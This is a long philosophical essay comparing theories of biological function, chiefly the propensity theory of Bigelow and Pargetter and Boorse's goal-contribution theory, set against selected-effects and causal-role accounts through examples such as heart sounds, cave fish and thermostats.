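# Propensity and goal-contribution theories of biological function

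## The two standard accounts of function and what they leave out

Biologists routinely say what the parts of organisms are for. The function of the heart is to pump blood, that of the kidney is to remove waste from the blood, and that of myelin, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres, is to help signals travel efficiently. Philosophers of biology disagree about what makes such statements true. A heart pumps blood, makes a thudding noise and takes up room in the chest, but only the pumping counts as its function. A theory of function is meant to explain why. Such theories apply to traits, which are any parts, processes or behaviours of an organism that might have a function.

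Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, start from the puzzle that stating the function of a thing that exists now means mentioning something that would happen later. Teeth are for pulping food, which happens after the teeth appear. Often the later event never happens. Most bees never use their stings, but a sting still has a function, so the function can't simply be the future event. It is also hard to see how mentioning that event could explain anything about the sting, since causes come before their effects. Nor is a function just any effect that someone finds interesting. Mist makes rainbows, but physicists don't think that this is its function.

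### Selected effects

According to the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier traits of the same type. Its best-known defenders are Neander (2022, first published in 1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, and Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants than animals whose hearts pumped badly, which is part of why hearts exist today, so pumping is the heart's function. Those ancestral hearts also made a noise, but the noise didn't contribute to the spread of hearts, so it is a by-product. The account also explains how the unused sting can have a function, since its function depends on what past stings did, whether or not this one ever does the same.

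Neander's fuller definition, which Buller quotes, fixes an item's function by what items of its type did for the organism's ancestors. A type is a kind of trait, such as the human heart, and a token is one instance of it, such as a particular patient's heart. A token heart is therefore for pumping because of what other hearts did, even if it cannot pump. According to Millikan, a heart that can't pump is still a heart because it descends, by reproduction, from hearts that did pump and that exist in the lineage because they pumped. She argues that resemblance isn't enough to make it a heart, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one.

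An earlier, looser version of the idea shows why the definition includes natural selection. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample, which Garson retells in *Function and Teleology*. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping chemical knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, so by Wright's definition that is its function, which is absurd. Requiring a history of natural selection excludes this case, because the leak never won out over a rival. But the requirement also makes the definition less general. A newly invented tool has a function from its first day because of its designer's intentions, and it is not obvious how natural selection could account for that.

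The definition also needs a time limit. Selection once favoured the eyes of some cave-dwelling fish for seeing, but those eyes have shrunk to useless remnants, which biologists describe as functionless rather than broken. Many defenders now count only recent selection. Paul Griffiths's proposal is the most exact of those Garson covers. He makes the period long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, a trait that did nothing useful should have begun to waste away.

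Another objection is that William Harvey knew nothing of natural selection when he announced in 1628 that the heart's function was to circulate the blood, so it seems he can't have meant what the selected-effects account takes "function" to mean. Millikan replies that her definition is like the chemist's statement that water is H2O, which is about what water is, not what speakers have in mind. Neander does claim to analyse a concept, but it is modern biologists' concept, not Harvey's. This difference affects what can count as a counterexample. If Millikan is right about the kind of definition she is giving, an imaginary case in which people would happily speak of a function does not refute her, any more than people mistaking fool's gold for gold refutes the chemist's account of gold.

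### Causal roles

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, leaves history out. On his causal-role account, a part's function is relative to an analysis of what the system can do. The part has the function of doing F if and only if it can do F in that system and the analysis successfully explains the system's capacity partly by citing that ability. His model is an assembly line. We explain how the line can produce a car, for example, by listing the simpler things each worker and machine can do and the order in which they do them. A worker may also whistle, but whistling does not appear in the explanation, so it is not the worker's function on the line.

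Pumping easily counts as a function of the heart on Cummins's account, because physiologists cite it when they explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart's sound is a harder case. Cummins imagines someone analysing the body's capacity to produce a general "circulatory noise", to which each vessel adds a murmur and the heart adds the throb. Relative to that analysis, the heart's function might well be to throb audibly. Cummins replies that the analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis of this kind has more explanatory interest the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. Explaining a noise by adding up smaller noises has little interest by any of these measures. But Cummins accepts that this is a matter of degree, with no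 sharp line below which talk of functions becomes wrong.

His account also handles the bee's sting. It holds that ascribing a function to something partly means ascribing a disposition to it, which is a readiness to behave in a certain way in the right circumstances. A sting that is never used can still have that disposition, just as a glass that never breaks can be fragile.

### What philosophers ask of a theory

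The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) sets out three demands that have become the usual test for a theory of function. The theory should distinguish functions from lucky effects, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It should also allow for malfunction, a trait's failure to perform its function, and let function statements explain something. The entry adds that not everyone accepts all three demands and that they are not strict conditions of adequacy.

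The selected-effects account handles lucky effects well, since no ancestor left more offspring by having a nose that suited spectacles. The causal-role account handles them less well. Cummins relies on the distinction between functions and lucky effects when he criticises other people's theories. He says that adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people to lose harmful fat, but that this is not its function. Yet his own definition does not seem to exclude this effect once a physiologist sets out to explain how bodies lose fat.

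The two accounts differ most clearly on malfunction. On the selected-effects account, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its ancestry is unchanged. On Cummins's account, a thing with the function of pumping must be able to pump, so the diseased heart has lost that function. Cummins knows this and rejects the demand that a theory of function allow for malfunction. Paul Davies and Arno Wouters also deny that malfunction matters much to the way biologists ascribe functions, and Wouters suspects that the demand comes from philosophers of mind, who want biological failure as a model for false belief. Davies argues that the selected-effects account can't allow for malfunction either, because if being a heart is a matter of having the heart's function, a thing that can't perform that function is not a heart, and so not a malfunctioning one. According to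 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers by sorting traits into types partly by their structure. Giving up malfunction seems hard to accept in medicine, at least, where doctors say that a failing kidney is not doing what it should, not merely that it has lost a function.

The demand for explanation covers two questions about a trait, why it is there and what it does, a distinction that Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, takes from Justin Garson. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, illustrates the first question with zebras, which are said to have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. A selected-effects theorist can take that "because" at face value, since stripes deterred flies in the past and striped animals reproduced more as a result. Cummins thinks that citing a function never explains why a natural trait is present. In his view, an organism has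 a part because its genes specify it, whatever the part is good for, and the part's function explains how the organism manages some larger task. Both accounts therefore explain something, and a philosopher who thinks only one of them meets the demand has usually already decided which question matters.

### Where each falls short

The selected-effects account gives an uncomfortable result for new traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful structure that none of its ancestors had. The structure has no history of selection, so it has no function yet. Bigelow and Pargetter point out that if it then spreads, we can't say that it spread because of its function. The extreme case is an accidental double, an exact copy of a living person formed by chance from scattered molecules. Millikan regards the case as fantasy and is content to accept that nothing in the double has a function, including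 the thing that pumps its blood. Many readers have taken this result as a reason to look for a different account.

The causal-role account counts too many things as functions. Tugby collects some standard examples: rocks that help to widen a river delta, mists that make rainbows, and oncogenes, which are genes that can drive cancer. An oncologist can explain how a patient dies of cancer by breaking the process down into the simpler things that the tumour does, and relative to that analysis the tumour's contribution to the death is a function. Cummins's measures of explanatory interest, which helped somewhat to exclude the heart's noise, don't exclude this case. Death from cancer is a complicated process with much simpler parts, and he thinks functional analysis is worth doing for such processes.

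Garson defends Cummins by arguing that this complaint misses the point, because functional analysis is a style of explanation and was never meant to mark off a special class of systems. Some philosophers even count its extension to disease as a virtue. This seems fair as a defence of the method, but it leaves open what people mean when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood and that nothing has the function of killing the patient. The method also makes functions depend on what investigators want to explain. Bigelow and Pargetter object that hearts and teeth would have had their functions even if no one had ever taken an interest in them.

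### Two alternatives and where they belong

Bigelow and Pargetter propose the propensity theory, on which a trait has a function when it gives its bearer a survival-enhancing propensity. A propensity is a disposition that makes an outcome more or less probable in given circumstances, whether or not the outcome occurs. They model the theory on fitness, which many biologists and philosophers understand as an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce in a given environment. A fit animal may still be struck by lightning. On this view, the new mutation has a function from the start, and the unused sting has one because of what it would do if used. The tumour's deadly effects are not functions, since they make survival less likely.

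Goal-contribution accounts instead define a trait's function as its contribution to a goal of the system that contains it. A system is goal-directed, with or without a mind, if it tends to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbances and from varied starting points. The water content of human blood, for instance, stays at around 90 percent because the muscles release water into the blood when the level drops and the kidneys remove water when it rises. These activities count as functions because they help to hold the level steady. The most developed version is Boorse's biostatistical theory, which identifies a trait's normal function with its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a reference class (an age group of one sex of a species). A tumour that kills its host contributes to no goal of the host's, so it doesn't have this function on goal-contribution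 accounts either.

Both accounts are forward-looking, because they define a trait's function by what it is now disposed to bring about and not by its history. Philosophers classify them in different ways. Garson groups Cummins, Boorse, and Bigelow and Pargetter as "consequentialists", and separates them by whether a trait has to contribute to an investigator's interest, a goal, or fitness. *Nature's Purposes*, a 1998 anthology edited by Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and George Lauder, likewise places Cummins beside Bigelow and Pargetter under non-historical approaches. According to Tugby, some philosophers see the goal-contribution account as an extension of the causal-role one. Bigelow and Pargetter describe their theory as related to Boorse's but dissociate it from that of Cummins, whom they list among those who think there are no functions in nature. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia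 of Philosophy also keeps Cummins apart, and groups Boorse and Bigelow and Pargetter with Millikan and Neander as natural-selection theorists, some of whom look back at past selection and others forward from present fitness.

The label given to a theory affects what functions are expected to explain. The encyclopedia describes natural-selection theorists as mainly wanting to explain why traits are present in organisms, whereas the theorists Garson calls consequentialists have given up on that explanation. Neither description fits everyone it is meant to cover. Bigelow and Pargetter insist that a trait may survive because it has a function, which does not fit Garson's label. On Tugby's reading, Boorse leaves any such explanation to evolutionary theory rather than including it in the definition of function.

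## The propensity theory: function as a disposition that aids survival

### From past selection to a present disposition

Bigelow and Pargetter build their definition from a kind of case that the selected-effects account handles well. Sweating cools an animal, and natural selection has kept sweating for that reason. They then ask what in this history made cooling the function of sweating.

Sweating must have cooled animals when they were hot, since an animal that sweated only when it was cold would have gained nothing from it. In a statistically significant share of those cases, the cooling must have helped the animal survive.

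Even this pattern could arise by accident. A useless lump on an animal's back might happen to deflect a predator's claw, and another fluke might save the next animal with one. Bigelow and Pargetter think that a long run of such flukes is very unlikely, but they also point out that life is such a large sample that many improbable things will have happened. A useless trait can also persist because it is linked to a useful one, if no variant ever has one without the other. They don't think the trait has a function in either case. Sweating differs from the lump because it gave animals a standing propensity to survive the heat, and their survival was what one would expect from that propensity.

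The first animal that sweated had this propensity before selection had acted on sweating, since it already had a better chance of surviving in hot weather than it would have had otherwise. Bigelow and Pargetter conclude that sweating had its function from the start. On their definition, a trait has a function if it now gives its bearer a survival-enhancing propensity, and its particular function is the effect by which it does so. The trait's history is irrelevant, so organs would have functions even in a world that came into existence five minutes ago.

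The argument doesn't quite establish this conclusion. The flukes suggest that a record of survival is not enough for a function unless a propensity lies behind it, but they don't show that a propensity is enough without the record. A selected-effects theorist can agree about the flukes, since a run of lucky accidents isn't selection for anything, and still require both the propensity and the history. Bigelow and Pargetter only suggest that the propensity is enough. Their main reason is that functions, like fitness, should be able to explain why creatures survive, which they think is impossible if past survival is what makes something a function.

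### Natural habitats

The same trait can help an animal in one place and kill it in another, so Bigelow and Pargetter define functions relative to the creature's "natural habitat". They admit that people may disagree about what this is, but say that many useful scientific concepts contain a parameter like this. They think that when an environment changes suddenly, we go on treating the old one as the natural habitat for a while before switching to the new one. They accept that it is vague when we switch, and that the term doesn't clearly apply to domestic animals.

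Under this definition, a trait's function depends on what the trait would do in the animal's natural habitat, even if the animal never lives there. A zoo-born polar bear's fur would keep it warm on the Arctic ice, so the fur has the function of keeping the bear warm even if the bear spends its life in Spain.

Bigelow and Pargetter also apply the idea of a habitat inside the body. An organ's habitat is the rest of the organism, and a cell's is the organ around it. This lets them account for organs that work well in a failing body. Suppose a patient is dying of heart disease and their healthy kidneys can no longer improve their chances of survival. The kidneys are still performing their function, because they would aid survival if the heart were working normally. Systems and subsystems at different levels can therefore have functions, each judged on the assumption that its surroundings are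 normal. These levels can also extend beyond the organism, from a microscopic organism in a pond to the forest that contains the pond and on to the biosphere. This treatment does not cover an organ that has itself lost the ability to do its job, which is a harder problem for the theory.

The trouble is the word "healthy". Bigelow and Pargetter describe an organ's natural habitat as a functioning, healthy system of parts of the type usual for the species. But a healthy heart is presumably one that performs its function. To find out what the kidneys' function is, we have to imagine them beside a healthy heart, and to find out what a healthy heart does, we have to imagine it beside healthy kidneys. Bertrand (2011), in *Proper environment and the SEP account of biological function*, calls this viciously circular and credits the objection to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. ("SEP" stands for survival-enhancing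 propensity.)

One way out is to drop "healthy" and keep "usual for the species". This breaks the circle but brings statistics into the definition, which Bigelow and Pargetter had tried to avoid. Another is to determine all the functions together, by finding a set of organ activities that each aid survival given the others. The circularity would then be no worse than that of simultaneous equations, but there may be more than one solution. Bertrand, again following Plantinga, imagines a heart that beats only 15 times a minute in a person whose aorta has elastic holes in it. The two defects together leave the person better off than either would alone, but neither organ is working properly. We could add that the right solution is the one with the best overall chance of survival, which would exclude the slow heart and leaky aorta. Bigelow and Pargetter don't propose this, but it suggests that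 the circularity is a repairable fault in their wording.

A simpler repair would replace the natural habitat with the trait's current surroundings. Critics often read the theory this way, but Bertrand thinks it gives absurd results. We would have to ask what the function of bile secretion is in a donated liver on its way between two bodies. Canada geese fly from northern Canada as far south as South Carolina, and we would have to reconsider the functions of their organs at every stage of the journey. The most serious case is a miner trapped in a small chamber with little oxygen. If her heart is abnormally slow and her breathing abnormally shallow, these defects happen to help her survive. It seems wrong to say that her heart and lungs are therefore working properly.

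The miner's chamber is too short-lived to count as a natural habitat, so the theory seems to need a minimum duration. Adrian Bardon proposed in 2007 that the trait must aid survival in circumstances that have been common for the species. These circumstances must have lasted long enough, and occurred often enough, to affect the species' shared genes and the genetic mechanism behind the trait. Bertrand objects that some functional traits belong only to local populations. In the Tularosa Basin of New Mexico, the ground changes from black lava to white gypsum within 25 kilometres, and the pocket mice range from nearly black to nearly white to match it. Dark fur hides mice on the lava from birds, but dark ground has never been common for the species as a whole. If the requirement applies to smaller groups instead, it may be too easy to meet. Bertrand imagines seven houseflies that inherit leaky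 air sacs. Five of them also inherit slow, shallow breathing, and only these five survive to breed. Slow breathing is now common to the whole population, but it still looks like a lucky malfunction.

Bertrand proposes that the trait must aid survival in circumstances in which the population persists, or will persist, for an evolutionarily significant time. Bertrand measures this time as Griffiths does when limiting the selected-effects account, so it is shorter for bacteria than for humans. Bertrand accepts that whether a trait has a function today may then depend on what happens later. For example, if the flies' mutations last long enough, slow breathing was an adaptation from the start.

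This requirement solves the problem of the miner but creates another. Bertrand takes it to mean that the trait itself must be present in the population for the whole period. A useful mutation that a flood wipes out in its first generation would then never have had a function. On the original theory, it had a function and was lost through bad luck, which was one of the theory's attractions. It would be better to apply the time limit only to the trait's surroundings, inside and outside the body. A new mutation in an old environment could then have a function at once. The trapped miner's slow heart and the flies' slow breathing would still have none, because the chamber and the leaky air sacs are too new.

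### How much help is enough

Bigelow and Pargetter deliberately leave "survival-enhancing" undefined. They expect that it will eventually have to be defined using the probability calculus, and say they are defending a family of theories without trying to pick the correct one. They mention two possible definitions. Let *p* be the probability that an animal in its natural habitat survives for some period with the trait, and *q* the probability that it would survive without it. A threshold reading requires the trait to raise the probability of survival above some fixed level *c*, so that *p* is greater than both *q* and *c*. A difference reading requires the trait to make survival significantly more probable, so that *p* − *q* is greater than some amount *d*.

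These can give opposite answers. The table uses invented numbers, with *c* set at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1.

| Trait | Without it (*q*) | With it (*p*) | Function on the threshold reading? | Function on the difference reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage in a hatchling that most predators eat | 0.10 | 0.30 | No | Yes |
| Slightly thicker fur in an animal with few dangers | 0.90 | 0.91 | Yes | No |
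| A harder shell | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |

The threshold reading gives implausible results for species whose young mostly die. It implies that the hatchling's camouflage, which triples its chance of survival, has no function. It implies the same of the hatchling's heart, which raises that chance from 0 to 0.30. A defender could set a different threshold for each species, but would then need a principled way of choosing each one.

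The difference reading is more plausible, but if *d* is large, it excludes small benefits like that of the thicker fur, even though natural selection can act on small benefits that last for many generations. The result also depends on what we imagine in place of the trait. Most people can live with one kidney, so removing either one alone makes little difference to their chances of survival. It would be odd to conclude that neither kidney has a function. We could compare having both with having neither, but the definition gives no general rule for choosing the comparison.

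The theory also leaves open how long the creature has to survive, and whether survival is all that matters. Producing milk may do nothing for a mother's own survival, though it is vital to her offspring. Theories of fitness have a similar difficulty. In *The Conceptual Foundation of the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Mayne discusses the standard example of an animal that has many young but passes on a delayed sterility, so that its line dies out a few generations later. Judged by its expected number of offspring, the animal would seem very fit. Mayne accepts more than one measure of reproductive success and chooses between them by their usefulness in biology. Bigelow and Pargetter could perhaps do the same with "enhancement", but then some traits would have a function on one acceptable measure but not another.

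All these probabilities are propensities, which we can't simply infer from how many animals survive. Suppose that 20 animals have a trait and each has a 0.6 chance of surviving the winter, independently of the others. On average 12 will survive, but about 13% of the time fewer than half will. Now suppose that 20 other animals lack the trait and each has a 0.5 chance. The trait helps, but in nearly a third of winters at least as many animals will survive without it as with it. An observer who saw one such winter might wrongly conclude that the trait was useless.

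Larger numbers make this kind of mistake less likely. With 200 animals that have the trait, the chance that fewer than half survive falls to about 0.2%. Mayne makes the same point about evolution in general. Each population is like a coin with its own bias, and actual outcomes match expected ones more reliably in large populations. Frequencies are therefore good evidence of propensities, especially in large populations. But Bigelow and Pargetter insist that frequencies are only evidence, and name this as the main difference between their theory and those of Boorse and William Wimsatt, which rest on what is statistically normal.

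### Hard cases

If functions depend on dispositions, two traits with the same dispositions should have the same function. Sandra Mitchell, whose objection *Nature's Purposes* summarises, thinks monarch and viceroy butterflies are a counterexample. The monarch is poisonous, and the viceroy mimics it. Their colour patterns have very similar dispositions, since both keep predators away, but the function of the monarch's pattern is to warn of poison, while the function of the viceroy's is to imitate the monarch.

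The propensity theorist has a fair reply to this. If the viceroy is harmless, as the example requires, its pattern helps only where predators have learned from monarchs to avoid it. If the monarchs disappeared, predators would eventually learn to eat viceroys. Monarchs don't depend on viceroys in this way. Two dispositions can differ even if they produce the same behaviour in one set of conditions, just as two glasses that both survive a short fall may not both survive a long one.

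Traits that have lost their use are a better test, because the propensity theory and the selected-effects account can disagree about them. If a trait no longer aids survival in the natural habitat, Bigelow and Pargetter say that it has no function. They take the selected-effects account to imply that its function is still whatever it evolved to do. People sometimes talk that way, as when they say that a trait has a certain function that unfortunately does harm these days. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the trait had this function in the past, and that little is gained by insisting that it still does.

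This seems right for traits like the shrunken eyes of cave fish, but it is less of an advantage than it was in 1987. Selected-effects theorists who count only recent selection also say that those eyes have lost their function. And when the environment has changed only recently, Bigelow and Pargetter may still treat the old one as the natural habitat, so the trait keeps its function on their theory too. Both theories therefore allow a delay between losing the use and losing the function. Its length depends on how long selection has been absent on the selected-effects theory, and on how long we go on calling the old environment natural on Bigelow and Pargetter's.

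A harder case for the propensity theory is Cummins's example of pigeons whose circumstances change so that flying no longer helps them survive or reproduce. *Nature's Purposes* reports his view that we would still call enabling flight a function of their wings. On his own account it would be one, because the wings still help to explain how pigeons fly. Bigelow and Pargetter can agree only for as long as the pigeons' old environment counts as their natural habitat. After enough time, they would have to say that the wings still made flight possible but no longer had that as their function. Many people would find this strange while the birds still flew well, even if they would accept it about a withered eye.

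A trait can also gain a use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, later kept animals warm, and later still helped them fly. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for such changes. On the propensity theory, a trait gets its new function as soon as it starts to aid survival in the natural habitat, even if selection has not yet acted on the new use. Bigelow and Pargetter think this is usually the right result, but they raise an awkward exception.

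Doctors listen to the heart to diagnose disease, so the sound of the heartbeat now helps people survive. Under the propensity theory, the sound should therefore have the function of alerting doctors. Bigelow and Pargetter agree that this sounds wrong. The selected-effects account gives the more natural answer that the sound has no such function, since its usefulness to doctors doesn't explain why hearts make it.

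They reply that our reluctance comes instead from the sound being an automatic by-product of pumping, which everyone would have whether or not doctors paid attention to it. The sound therefore contributes to the person's survival but not to its own, and they call this a redundant sort of contribution. They say that a careful version of the theory should perhaps exclude automatic contributions, but they don't write one, and they treat the case as too complicated to settle anything.

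The reply seems to identify what is odd about the example, but it doesn't follow from their definition. On that definition, a trait has a function if it makes the creature more likely to survive, and the sound does. To exclude it, they would need to add that the trait must tend to persist because it helps. This would be a large change, because it would bring the theory close to the selected-effects account, with present and future selection in place of past selection. It might also exclude too much. Working muscles give off heat whether or not an animal needs warming, but it isn't obviously wrong to say that one of their functions is to keep a mammal warm.

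Some features of the sound are also avoidable. Suppose that some people inherited louder heartbeats, that doctors caught their illnesses earlier as a result, and that they left more children. Loudness would then contribute to its own spread, and the by-product reply would no longer apply. Loud heartbeats might then have the function of alerting doctors. If so, ordinary heart sounds lack this function only because this kind of variation has never appeared.

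Bigelow and Pargetter mention that the sound has helped only recently and only in some countries, so they could have replied instead that our natural habitat doesn't yet include doctors. But after enough centuries of medicine it would, so this reply only postpones the problem. They could also say that the sound raises the average person's chances too little to count, but a limit strict enough to exclude it would also exclude many small advantages that selection can act on. So they must either accept the strange function or add the condition about persistence. Adding the condition seems better, even if it excludes a few plausible functions. The ethologist Robert Hinde had already suggested something like it in 1975.

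### Variants

Hinde distinguished a weak sense of function from a strong one. The weak sense concerns what a trait is good for. We can understand that wings are good for flying, for example, without knowing whether flight helps the bird survive. The strong sense concerns the consequences through which natural selection maintains the trait. Diagnosis is a function of heart sounds only in the weak sense, because they are useful for it but selection doesn't maintain them for that reason. Hinde regarded the two senses as ends of a spectrum, and thought that laboratory experiments tend to support only claims about weak function.

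*Nature's Purposes* treats strong function as a version of the selected-effects account, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among forward-looking theories. Hinde's use of the present tense may explain the disagreement. Selection that is maintaining a trait now has usually done so for some time and will continue to, so either reading fits most examples. The two readings give different results for a new mutation, which selection hasn't yet had time to maintain.

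Denis Walsh's relational theory, also from 1996, removes the need to decide which habitat is the natural one. On this theory, a trait's function is the way it contributes to fitness, always relative to a selective regime. In *A Taxonomy of Functions*, Walsh and Ariew (1996) define the regime as all the living and non-living factors in the trait's environment that could affect the fitness of individuals with the trait. These factors include social, developmental and physiological ones, so the other organs of the body are part of the regime. A regime may be past, present or both.

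This changes many of the earlier difficulties. The eyes of the cave fish have the function of seeing relative to the sunlit water where their ancestors lived, and no function relative to the cave, so we don't need to ask how long the old habitat remains natural. A regime also doesn't have to consist of "healthy" organs, so the circularity doesn't arise in the same form. Mentioning fitness also brings in reproduction, which resolves the problem of the mother's milk.

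But Walsh's theory doesn't by itself specify which regime matters when someone asks what a trait is for. Heart sounds may have the function of alerting doctors relative to a world with good hospitals, and the trapped miner's slow heart may be functional relative to the chamber, if such a brief environment can be a regime at all. Biologists who say that the heart's function is to pump blood don't usually mention a regime. Walsh can reply that they leave it out because it is obvious, as people do when they say that a car is moving without adding "relative to the road". This is reasonable for hearts, but in the disputed cases people disagree about which regime to use. The theory clarifies their disagreement but doesn't settle it.

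Antoine Dussault and Frédéric Bouchard extended the propensity theory to ecosystems in 2017. Ecologists often talk about the function of a species within a lake or forest, but ecosystems don't reproduce or form lineages as animals do, so a theory based on ordinary natural selection is hard to apply to them. Dussault and Bouchard replace survival and reproduction with persistence. On their account, a part of an ecosystem has a function when it contributes to the ecosystem's propensity to persist. *Functions and Ecology* traces the idea to an earlier account of Bouchard's, which was forward-looking, following Bigelow and Pargetter.

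On this view, plants that hold the soil together after a fire have a function in the forest if they make the forest more likely to recover. Organisms that hasten a lake's collapse don't get a function from doing so, though they could on Cummins's account if an ecologist wanted to explain the collapse. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) lists the propensity theory among four general theories that philosophers of ecology now defend.

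Odenbaugh, in *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, prefers Cummins's account and objects that ecologists rarely give evidence of an ecosystem's propensity to persist. This counts against the propensity view as a description of what ecologists mean by "function", though it doesn't show that ecosystems lack such propensities. The evidence would also be harder to get for ecosystems than for animals. A biologist can compare hundreds of mice with and without dark fur, but may have only one lake of a given kind to study, and we can learn very little about a probability from a single case. It also isn't always clear what counts as persistence. A lake that slowly fills with sediment and becomes a marsh can be described as having ceased to exist or as having changed, and the functions of the plants that trapped the sediment depend on which description we choose.

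## Boorse's biostatistical theory: typical contributions to survival and reproduction

The propensity theory ties functions to survival, but it doesn't explain why survival should count when traits' other effects do not. Boorse answers that functions are contributions to goals, and that survival is one of an organism's goals. He needs a definition of "goal" that covers plants and kidneys as well as people, so the definition can't require a mind.

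### Goals without minds

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow (not the Bigelow of the propensity theory) proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, or "purpose controlled by feed-back", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A system with negative feedback detects the difference between its present state and a target, and responds in a way that reduces it. Thermostats, speed governors and self-guiding weapons were making it natural to talk about the goals of machines, and the three wanted one account for machines and animals.

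Others soon offered definitions that didn't depend on feedback. Richard Braithwaite looked for a pattern in behaviour, in which different causal chains lead to the same end in different circumstances. Gerd Sommerhoff required that a system's response suit its circumstances, and that the response would have changed to suit different ones. Ernest Nagel held that a system is goal-directed because of the way its parts are organised. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds two ideas at the core of this tradition:

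- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it makes up for disturbances, within a certain range, so that it stays on course. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did nothing about it.

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when a room falls to 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C. The room ends up between these temperatures whether it starts at 12°C or 18°C, so the system is plastic. If someone opens a window, the heater runs longer, so the system is also persistent. On a very cold night with every window open, the heater may run constantly while the room keeps cooling. The disturbance is then outside the range that the system can handle, which doesn't show that the system lacks a goal.

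The human body keeps its temperature at about 37°C in a similar way, but by more means. In the cold, muscles shiver and blood vessels in the skin narrow. In the heat, the vessels widen and the skin sweats. Each response is roughly what the situation requires, and a different temperature would have produced a different response. If functions are contributions to goals, one function of shivering is to help keep the body at 37°C.

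None of this depends on history. As Tugby explains, these theorists thought that a designer's intentions were neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have a goal. A thermostat that came together by accident would have the same goal as one made in a factory, and Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might be organised to home in on innocent people, whatever its designer wanted. The accidental double that is a problem for the selected-effects account would therefore have goals from its first moment, and its organs would have functions.

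### Marbles and missing mice

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it rolls back if someone pushes it up the side. It seems both plastic and persistent, but few people would say it has a goal. Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding a third condition, "orthogonality", to exclude such cases. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the condition somewhat obscure, but explains that it is meant to rule out processes that simply follow from a physical law. Roughly, the disturbance and the response must be able to vary independently. If we cut the thermostat's wire, the room can be cold while the heater stays off, but we can't push the marble up the side without also producing the force that brings it back.

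This condition gives the right answer for the marble, but it isn't clear that the reason is a good one. Someone could flatten the bowl, and then the marble would stay where it was pushed. The condition separates the two cases only if we treat the shape of the bowl as fixed but allow that the wire might have been different.

Israel Scheffler raised another problem in 1959. A cat crouches at a mousehole with no mouse inside. Nothing the cat does can be required for catching a mouse that doesn't exist. Its crouch would also suit catching a bird, so we apparently can't tell from its behaviour which goal it has. One reply, which Tugby discusses, is to look at what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out. It would have chased the mouse and adjusted its path as the mouse ran.

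In response, Boorse made two changes to Sommerhoff's definition, which Grim (1977) sets out and criticises in *Further Notes on Functions*. First, the behaviour only has to be appropriate to the goal, meaning that it is of a kind that leads to catching mice when they are there. Second, if the behaviour suits several ends, its goal is the one that the internal mechanism behind it normally serves.

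Grim imagines a cat whose one aim in life is to look sinister. She crouches by mouseholes only to look sinister, but when she hunts mice, she does that in a sinister way too. The mechanism behind her crouch guides everything she does, so Boorse's second change can't identify looking sinister as the goal of this crouch. Grim also describes a person who tries an easy way of getting something but would give up if it failed, because the only other way is exhausting. This person has a goal but wouldn't have done whatever the goal required. The second example is weaker, since Boorse asks only for adjustment within some range of circumstances, and most people who try something easy will make easy adjustments.

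Okasha concludes that attempts to define goals by behaviour have arguably failed. No version can exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process, and allow for goals that are never reached, all at once. He thinks what goal-directed processes have in common may instead be that each has an inner representation of its goal. If they don't have this in common, people may just be projecting goals onto processes that remind them of conscious aims.

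This is a serious objection to a general theory of goals, but Boorse doesn't need such a theory to explain the functions of organs. He needs only the claim that whole organisms tend towards survival and reproduction. The evidence for that claim is much better than the evidence about a single crouch, because it includes all the ways members of a species cope with cold, hunger, injury and predators. The possibility of projection is more worrying. If observers merely project goals onto organisms, they also project the functions that Boorse derives from those goals. *Rethinking Biological Functions* presents Gualtiero Piccinini's newer goal-contribution account, which moves away from goal-directed systems partly because of problems with them.

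### Which goals count

An organ can also have the wrong target. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, describes an example from Peter Melander in which the kidneys start keeping the blood's water content at a level that will kill the animal. They do this as reliably as healthy kidneys maintain the proper level, so a definition based only on behaviour counts the deadly level as their goal.

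In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Boorse deals with this problem by ranking an organism's goals in a hierarchy of means and ends. For example, cells make compounds that help muscles contract. Muscles contribute to behaviour such as building nests or catching prey, which contributes to survival and reproduction. A part's function is its ultimate contribution to the goals at the top. Maintaining the deadly water level contributes to neither survival nor reproduction, so it is not a function. The hierarchy also explains why the kidneys' function is to remove waste rather than to keep the bladder full, though they do both equally regularly.

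It is less clear which goals belong at the top. Under Sommerhoff's definition, if reaching one goal reliably causes another result, that result is usually a goal too. An animal that feeds itself may also help preserve its species, its genes and the balance of its ecosystem. Boorse accepts that biologists' interests must settle which of these goals matter, and that ecologists and geneticists may choose differently. He infers from physiology textbooks that physiologists choose individual survival and reproduction. In 2002, in a passage that Bourgeois quotes, he argued more confidently that this choice is "not arbitrary", since life is itself a kind of natural goal-directedness.

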